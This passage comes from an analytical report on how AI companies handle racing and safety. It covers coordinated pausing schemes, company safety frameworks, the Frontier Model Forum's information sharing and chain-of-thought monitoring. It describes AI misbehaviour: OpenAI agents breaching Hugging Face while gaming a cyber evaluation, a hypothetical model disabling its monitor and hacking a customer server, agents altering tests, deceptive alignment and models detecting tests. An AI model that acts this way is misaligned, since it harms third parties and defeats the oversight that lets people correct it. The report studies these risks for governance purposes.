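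One objection is that the warnings were promotional, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful, which helps the companies selling it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and Axios reported that some critics accused the letter's signatories of exaggerating what current models could do. Many signatories were academics with no product to sell. The letter's organisers also wanted companies to stop making more powerful versions of the product, which would be an odd way to advertise it. That reply works less well for the extinction statement, which the companies' own leaders signed without having to give anything up.

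OpenAI's conduct in 2026 counts against reading the warnings as purely promotional. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own model training, and few companies would break into someone else's systems for publicity. Still, a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are poor evidence of whether the danger is real.

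Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had undermined their credibility with the AI developers whose help they needed. He seems to have been partly right. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* supported the idea but responded that "we've heard this before" and recalled the failed pause.

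### A pause that starts with a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that companies should pause when there is evidence of danger, rather than for a fixed period. Developers would pause whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. This partly answers Amodei's later objection, since a pause would begin only when researchers had a dangerous model to study. Alaga and Schuett thought safety research would be particularly valuable at that point.

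The scheme has five steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an invented company, Northgate, is training a model called Heron.

1. **Testing.** Testers give Heron a cloud account and a little money, and see whether it can copy itself to a new server and keep running. Northgate has agreed in advance that a model fails if it manages this in 5 of 20 attempts. Heron manages it in 7.
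2. **Pausing.** Northgate stops training and fine-tuning Heron, delays its scheduled training runs and does not release the model. It does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and holds back related research papers.
3. **Notifying the others.** Two competitors, Calder and Pell, learn of the result. Calder is training a model of about the same size on similar data, so it pauses too. Pell builds only small models and carries on.
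4. **Investigating.** Northgate cuts Heron off from outside networks, guards it against theft and tries to find out why it failed. It then retrains the model and plans safeguards, such as releasing it in stages. Calder also strengthens its own safeguards.
5. **Resuming.** Northgate can restart when Heron meets a safety threshold, perhaps no more than 1 success in 20 on a wider set of tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

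The numbers are made up, because Alaga and Schuett left the thresholds open. They wanted the danger threshold to be high, since a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They also did not define a "similar" model, so Calder could argue that its model has a different design and keep training. Even if Calder pauses, it will probably want to restart before Northgate does. The scheme also cannot recall a model that anyone can already download, so Alaga and Schuett said participants should not open-source frontier models at all.

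How well the scheme would deal with a reluctant Calder depends on who runs it. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions:

| Version | Who tests | Who tells competitors | What enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Developers, by publishing results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | Other developers and contractual penalties | The developers together |
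| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator with power to fine | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because it is close to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett liked it least. Northgate could design its tests so that Heron stays just below the threshold, and Calder would face nothing worse than bad publicity for carrying on.

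Under a pausing agreement, a contract would bind both companies, with penalties that work like the fine in the two-company game. Calder could still break the contract and pay the penalty, and Alaga and Schuett doubted that companies would sign such a contract. The agreement might also violate competition law.

With a mutual auditor, the same people would run the same tests on Heron and on Calder's model, and both companies would need the auditor's permission to resume. Alaga and Schuett considered this close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They acknowledged that companies could lose billions of dollars on one auditor's judgment, and they thought ARC Evals was the only organisation then able to do the job. Companies could use several auditors instead, but they would find it harder to agree on a common threshold, and a company that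 had fallen behind might try to catch up by triggering a pause.

Alaga and Schuett thought the law should eventually require pausing, because compliance would be highest and a democratic government would have a say in decisions that affect everyone. But laws take time, companies might lobby to weaken them, and terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to define in a way that lasts.

### How far experts supported it

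Alaga and Schuett cited a survey, on which Schuett was the lead author, to show that experts took the idea seriously. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what labs building AGI should do, and 51 replied. Of those who rated each statement, 98% agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that a lab should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous ones.

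These figures support coordinated pausing less strongly than they appear to. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves and acknowledged that their list probably favoured people they already knew. The statements were also abstract, and it is easy to agree that a lab should stop when a model is "sufficiently dangerous" if nobody says how dangerous that is. The statement about pausing concerned only the lab that finds the problem, not its competitors. The 25 respondents who worked at AI labs agreed with it less strongly, averaging 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.9 for the others, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

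Notifying competitors turns one company's pause into a coordinated one, and the experts' answers on this were mixed. The statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models had the lowest average of all 50 statements, at 0.4, and only about 42% agreed with it. But the statement that labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs averaged 1.7. A failed test is arguably more like a near miss than a deployment, so the experts may have been more open to notifying competitors about one than the 0.4 average suggests.

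### Weak points in the scheme

Alaga and Schuett admitted that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, since nobody had tried it. They also listed ways it could go wrong. A leading company might pretend that its model had failed to make its competitors pause. Developers might keep refining their methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ended, and some safety techniques also make models more capable. A company might also release a different version of a model from the one auditors had approved. The released version of GPT-4, for example, differed from the one ARC Evals had tested.

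They were less worried that Chinese companies would catch up, because pauses would be short, US export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models for fear of their government's reaction. The last reason is much weaker now, given Alibaba's 2025 roadmap to superintelligence.

The scheme's biggest weakness is that it depends on the tests. Alaga and Schuett thought developers might train models to pass them, and suggested keeping some of the test material secret. But secrecy helps little if a model can tell that it is being tested, as models now often can. Alaga and Schuett also warned that tests which provoke dangerous behaviour could themselves be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, a cybersecurity evaluation on which OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their score. OpenAI then paused its training,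 as the scheme would have required, but no agreement obliged its competitors to do the same.

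## 2023 to early 2026: each company's own limits and what they say about competitors

In September 2023, shortly before Alaga and Schuett published their plan, Anthropic set its own rules for when it would stop in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to the entries *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The latest published versions are Anthropic's Version 3.4 (July 2026), Google DeepMind's Version 3.1 (April 2026) and OpenAI's Version 2 (April 2025), which OpenAI has said it is rewriting.

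For most of this period the frameworks were the closest thing the leading companies had to limits on development. Each company wrote its own, so each had to decide what to do if a competitor was less careful.

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) is a typical example. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

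Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model, with a score fixed in advance that suggests it may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs more study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The panel then makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

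OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those should be, so reaching any Critical threshold required it to "halt further development" until it had.

OpenAI chooses the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online post, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure the company had to be. That seems a little harsh, since a public threshold at least lets outsiders ask why a company released a model that crossed it, though they would have to rely largely on the company's own account of the tests.

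Testing can also fall short. In a review of its policy's first year, included in the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

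### Thresholds for self-improvement and escape

The thresholds most relevant to loss of control concern AI doing AI research. At OpenAI, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist or if it speeds up progress fivefold. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months.

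Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a different threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

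If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed, but OpenAI, judging by pace alone, would not. Even if both companies kept their promises exactly, they could respond to the same level of danger at different times.

Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that steady overall progress would not count as crossing it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend gives no sign of runaway improvement. This makes sense for detecting a sudden acceleration, but it is little help in detecting the gradual loss of control that Clymer and colleagues described, in which staff understand less and less of how each new model was made, because that could happen at any speed.

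Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved away from thresholds for autonomous replication. Under its first policy, Anthropic treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing instead, because it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered called for those safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication, which it defines to include resisting shutdown, to a list of "Research Categories", saying that its account of how replication could cause severe harm was not mature enough.

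In July 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would test whether models could copy themselves. Within two years, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a threshold at which that ability alone required a safeguard. The companies may have been right that models could not yet do much damage by copying themselves.

Misalignment is harder to turn into a threshold because it concerns what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's current policy has an entry for AI systems that people rely on heavily and have wide access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be able to act independently and deceptively enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or with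 the evidence about their safety. The entry depends partly on access, which a company can restrict even if it cannot make the model less capable.

The critical post pointed out that only OpenAI's cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI does list a safeguards report on misalignment for a model that is High in any category and can also work for a long time without human direction, but under the heading "Potential response".

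Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company began to address deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers', in February 2025. That September it extended part of its process to large-scale internal use of models capable of advanced AI research. "Large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk," it wrote in a post that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated the same post to announce Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

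### The promise made in Seoul

Most of these companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider severe risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

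This agreement went further than the White House commitments of 2023, because it covered development and what companies should do if a model was too dangerous. A Chinese company also signed it. But each of the sixteen signatories would set its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

Many of them did publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists twelve companies, including Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which joined the commitments later. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu AI are not on the list. The Seoul promise made no exception for companies whose competitors were less careful. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said that it "remains committed" to that promise, but two months later it wrote such an exception into its own framework.

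### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's exception lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer while sharing information to prove it.

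The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work between two companies with the same clause, since neither could go below the other. A third company without such a clause could still draw both down towards its own level, as long as they judged that the overall risk was no higher. OpenAI's advisory panel also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient.

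The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model is least protected, so one company's strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. But if a rival's misaligned agent escapes, OpenAI's own agents are no less likely to escape, and a second escape would add to the harm. OpenAI's conditions might rule out weaker safeguards in that case, because the overall risk would rise, but the clause covers all three categories without distinguishing between them.

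Google DeepMind has made a milder version of the point. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, it acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. The logic is similar to that for misuse, since thieves who want a powerful model will steal it from the company that guards it worst. On this account, Google DeepMind treats other companies' conduct as a limit on what its own measures can achieve, but not as a reason to weaken them.

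### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise was the most demanding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) worded it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research centre where Alaga and Schuett had worked, the company would have to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level of capability.

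The promise became harder to keep as models improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do.

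Anthropic gave a "collective action problem" as its reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

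There is no direct evidence that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would soon have had to keep it, though the timing raises that suspicion. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For each threshold, the recommendations call for a strong argument that the danger is under control, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will delay for safety's sake only in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

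| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments for safety | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
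| It has strong evidence that one of them has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the main case in the race models. In a later revision, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and it says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

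Some readers argued that less had changed than it seemed. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person pointed out that an earlier essay had presented such commitments mainly as a route to legislation and had discussed escape clauses. Another accepted this but noted that the essay also mentioned delaying development "if needed", and found it odd to read that as applying only if other developers delayed too. Anthropic's own account supports the second reader, as the company says its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

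Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's failings in the autumn of 2026. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. According to the blog thezvi, Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic is pursuing a "race to the top", raising industry standards by example, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

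That argument is plausible, but a company that has to stay at the frontier to do good will always have a reason not to fall behind, and there will nearly always be a competitor to point to. Anthropic's new policy also sets a weaker example. In the two-company game, when the danger is in the middle range, a company pauses if it is confident enough that its rival will. A believable promise from Anthropic to pause even if others did not would have given rivals that confidence, and the new policy gives them less.

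On the other hand, if rivals would race anyway, an unconditional promise would have given them the lead. Anthropic's conditional promises also resemble strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games, where a company holds back as long as the others do. In the 2013 model, too, a leader can be as careful as its lead allows.

Such a strategy works only if the companies can see what the others are doing and have made compatible promises. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless but does not commit it to slow down when a rival is careful. If every company adopted Anthropic's conditions, each could wait for the others to demonstrate their safety first. The companies had made their promises depend on one another without agreeing to anything together, and none was obliged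 to warn the others, share test results with them or pause for them.

The new policy no longer includes a promise to stop, but it adds some transparency about Anthropic's reasons for continuing. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly because others pose similar risks, it must explain how its rivals compare and what it has done to press for regulation. If that justification plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve.

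### Rules for models still in training

In September 2026 Altman criticized these policies for a different reason. He wrote that Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks had served their purpose but focused primarily on deploying finished models, not on what happens during development. According to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, he said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before any large training run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable.

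This is a fair description of OpenAI's framework, where testing mostly comes before a release and the High safeguards apply mainly at that point. It is less fair to Anthropic, whose original promise also covered training. Google DeepMind had also begun to cover internal use of some models. OpenAI's Critical thresholds do apply during development, and the company soon had to use one.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow the development and release of its Astra model because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that threshold. By then OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and judged them sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

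So a threshold did slow a company down, in one of several pauses that year. But in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document when Astra reached that level, so its leaders had to judge the safeguards without a published Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite also followed the breach of Hugging Face by another OpenAI model. That model was unreleased, so rules about releases could not have prevented the breach, which supports Altman's point.

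In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that by November a model had to pass one safety review before staff could use it and another before release. These are OpenAI's own rules, but Altman said he hoped other labs would develop their own versions, and that shared standards on misalignment and monitoring would lead to better outcomes.

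## 2023 to spring 2026: what the companies did together

While each company was writing its own safety framework, several also ran a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Its record is the best evidence of how far rivals will cooperate on safety when no law requires it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, days after making their commitments at the White House. The Forum announced an executive director that October, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page. The director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, his June 2026 statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

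To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company some months behind the leaders could qualify. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, all of which signed the Seoul commitments, are not members.

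The member companies control the Forum through a board of their own representatives. Four of the six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) had titles in policy or public affairs. The founders wrote in *Our purpose* that they would set up an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but the Forum's later description of its governance in *Our mission* mentions only the director and the members' representatives. The Forum has the US tax status of a business association, though it does not lobby. Members' fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member, a very small sum for companies of this size.

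The four founders and several philanthropic donors also set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research. The fund, which the Forum now puts at $12 million, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more, who together received just over $5 million. One grant helped produce a 322-question test of whether a model can solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses.

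The AI Safety Fund has been slow, paying out two rounds of funding in two years, though the closure of the institute that first managed it probably contributed. OpenAI alone has given £5.6 million to a £27 million fund for alignment research, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. That is more than the AI Safety Fund paid out in either round.

### What members may tell one another

The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what rivals could safely share. All the members signed the result, which the Forum announced in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

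- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A company might share the methods of a group of hackers, for example.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

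At first only members could take part. A company that receives information may use it for nine purposes, including testing models, detecting attacks and doing safety research, but not to improve its products in other ways. This limit is hard to enforce because the same research can improve both safety and products.

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. It had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data on "dual-use" prompts, meaning requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose in biology or cybersecurity. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum next.

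The update contains no figures, and no example of a company delaying or changing a release because of a rival's warning. In May the Forum wrote that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without an example. Secrecy about how to break safeguards is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on the Forum's account of how well the agreement works.

### How a warning would travel

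*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three processes that people often confuse. The invented companies from the coordinated pausing example can show how they fit together. Suppose Northgate and Calder belong to the Forum and Pell does not. Northgate discovers in testing that its model, Heron, can switch off the software that monitors it.

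1. **Information sharing.** Northgate may describe the problem to the other members, because autonomy is a capability of concern. Calder can then add a similar test or strengthen its own monitoring. Northgate may also brief a government agency informally. Pell hears nothing.
2. **Incident response.** Some weeks later, Heron switches off its monitor during real work and breaks into a customer's server. Northgate's technical, legal and security staff try to contain it, perhaps with outside investigators and, in a serious case, government agencies.
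3. **Incident reporting.** If the event meets a legal definition, such as California's, Northgate must notify the authority that the law names.

Northgate does not have to tell Calder anything, nor must Calder act on what it hears. The formal reports go only from the company to the authority. The Forum describes no way for the authority to warn Calder or Pell, so a competitor running a similar model might learn of the danger from the news.

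The Forum wants the law to define reportable incidents narrowly and to leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing. It argues that too many reports would make the serious ones harder to notice, and that companies would share less if sharing obliged them to report. Both points are sensible, but a near miss such as Heron's failed test may be the only warning before a serious loss of control. Under the Forum's proposal, the government would hear of it only if Northgate chose to tell someone.

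The Forum also asks for deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Such deadlines suit a full explanation of what went wrong, but companies with similar models would need a first, incomplete warning much sooner.

### How much of the work concerns loss of control

The Forum mentions "autonomous action and loss of control" at the start of the May brief as one of the risks that companies need to manage, but it has no workstream on this risk. The Forum's site lists five workstreams, on biology, cyber, nuclear risk, security and safety frameworks.

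The Forum's publications have a similar balance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Five of the briefs were about biology, and only one was mainly about models that might deceive people or pursue aims of their own.

The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), one of two technical reports that partly cover loss of control, treats "advanced autonomous behavior threats" as a third area of risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The category includes systems that pursue unintended goals and systems that improve themselves rapidly. The Forum wrote that these risks were entirely new and that there was no established way to assess them. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three areas, so a member could have left this one out.

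The other report, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), describes how little the safeguards can guarantee. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and pursue appropriate goals, but further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this. A model might also learn the wrong goal and behave well during training to avoid correction. The Forum acknowledged that the field had no reliable way to measure whether alignment training had worked, so it was hard to tell whether the same methods would work on stronger models.

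Some of the Forum's security work is about outside attackers but is also relevant to loss of control. In June 2026 it published a brief on securing AI agents. Meserole told Congress that one precaution is never to let a single agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside world. This makes it harder for an attacker who tricks the agent to steal the data, and it would also give a misaligned agent fewer ways to do harm.

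The brief most relevant to loss of control is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). Many advanced models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. A second program can read this text and raise an alarm if, say, a coding agent writes that it will alter a test so that its faulty program passes. The text is an imperfect record of the model's computation, and a model can do simple harmful things without writing anything down. But current models cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without the chain of thought, so a complicated plan is likely to appear in the text.

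The idea came from Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, who were writing in a personal capacity. Six months later the Forum recommended four practices to the whole industry:

- Developers should create tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and publish the results.
- They should avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", because a model could learn to write harmless-looking text while doing something else.
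- They should prefer designs that have to reason in readable text, at least until researchers have another way to see as much.
- They should count any loss of readability as a cost when they choose how to build a model.

A design with hidden reasoning might be cheaper or more capable, and the Forum warned that commercial pressure could make models harder to monitor. But it qualified two of the recommendations with "all else equal", a condition that fails when a competitor has a better product, and added that other considerations could override several of them. In 2026 an audit, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, looked for four indicators of how readable and useful models' reasoning is, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

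The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants included work on identifying deceptive behaviour. Judging by their titles, about three of the 11 projects in the second round concern control. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming by AI agents without access to the model's inner workings, and two other teams study how to oversee or discipline groups of agents.

The imbalance is probably due in part to the fact that companies can discuss misuse without revealing much about how they build their models, while a useful warning about misalignment might require them to describe an unreleased model or how they trained it.

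### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond sharing information and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published their results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight.

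The companies tested publicly available models in simulated situations, with some of the usual safety filters relaxed. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explained that the aim was to find the most worrying things a model might do if it had the chance, so the results don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

An online summary of the Anthropic findings reports that no model was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general chat models, cooperated with misuse more readily than comparable Claude models. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks, though ETCentric noted that reasoning was not always an advantage when it came to scheming.

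Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results in which a competitor's model behaved better than its own. The exercise also showed that two rivals could examine each other's products without a regulator or a long negotiation.

This testing required little sacrifice, however. Anyone can buy access to a public model and test it, so each company mainly gave the other permission to test with fewer filters. Neither saw the other's unreleased models, where a serious loss of control might well begin, and neither had agreed to delay anything if the results were bad. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which it said did substantially better on problems such as flattery. METR's pilot in early 2026 did cover internal models, but METR, an outside organisation, assessed them rather than another AI company.

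### Cooperation against model copying

From the spring of 2026, some members used the Forum to counter adversarial distillation, which also helped protect their income. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It is a common and often legitimate way to transfer abilities between models, but companies call it adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale in breach of the teacher model's terms of service.

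Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Pooling evidence makes sense because a company that spreads its questions across several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each.

Meserole presented this to Congress as a security matter. A student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards, and if its developer releases it openly, anyone can use it for cyberattacks. Foreign governments could also use copied models against the United States. He argued that efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail unless they also dealt with distillation.

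The commercial motive is equally clear. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) cited an estimate by US officials that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits every year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the effort as companies protecting their commercial edge against cheaper Chinese rivals.

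Both motives can be genuine, and the safety argument is not false just because it is profitable. But the episode is weak evidence about whether the same companies would slow down together. Unlike a company that pauses, one that shares evidence of copying risks almost nothing, and it gains even if the others do little in return. The companies did not need to trust each other or detect cheating, which are the hard parts of an agreement on pace.

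A joint campaign against copying by Chinese companies could help or hinder a later agreement. Any worldwide limit on development would need those companies to take part, and the campaign probably makes that harder to arrange. But copying shortens the leading companies' lead, so stopping it would give them more time for precautions, if they chose to use it that way.

### Early doubts and the record

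When the Forum began, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, saw "practically zero" chance that "diehard competitors" would find a common useful solution and get it adopted everywhere, including in open models (ITPro, *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*). Kate Devlin, of King's College London, welcomed the Forum in principle but warned against conflicts of interest.

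Litan was too pessimistic about whether rivals could agree on anything useful. In May 2025 the Forum described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In late 2026 it published the *FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which rates a jailbreak by what it unlocks and how easily people can find and use it, so that companies can assess the same problem consistently. A US standards body also has a project to standardise safety frameworks. Litan had hoped the companies would at least develop solutions that governments could enforce, and these are reasonable candidates.

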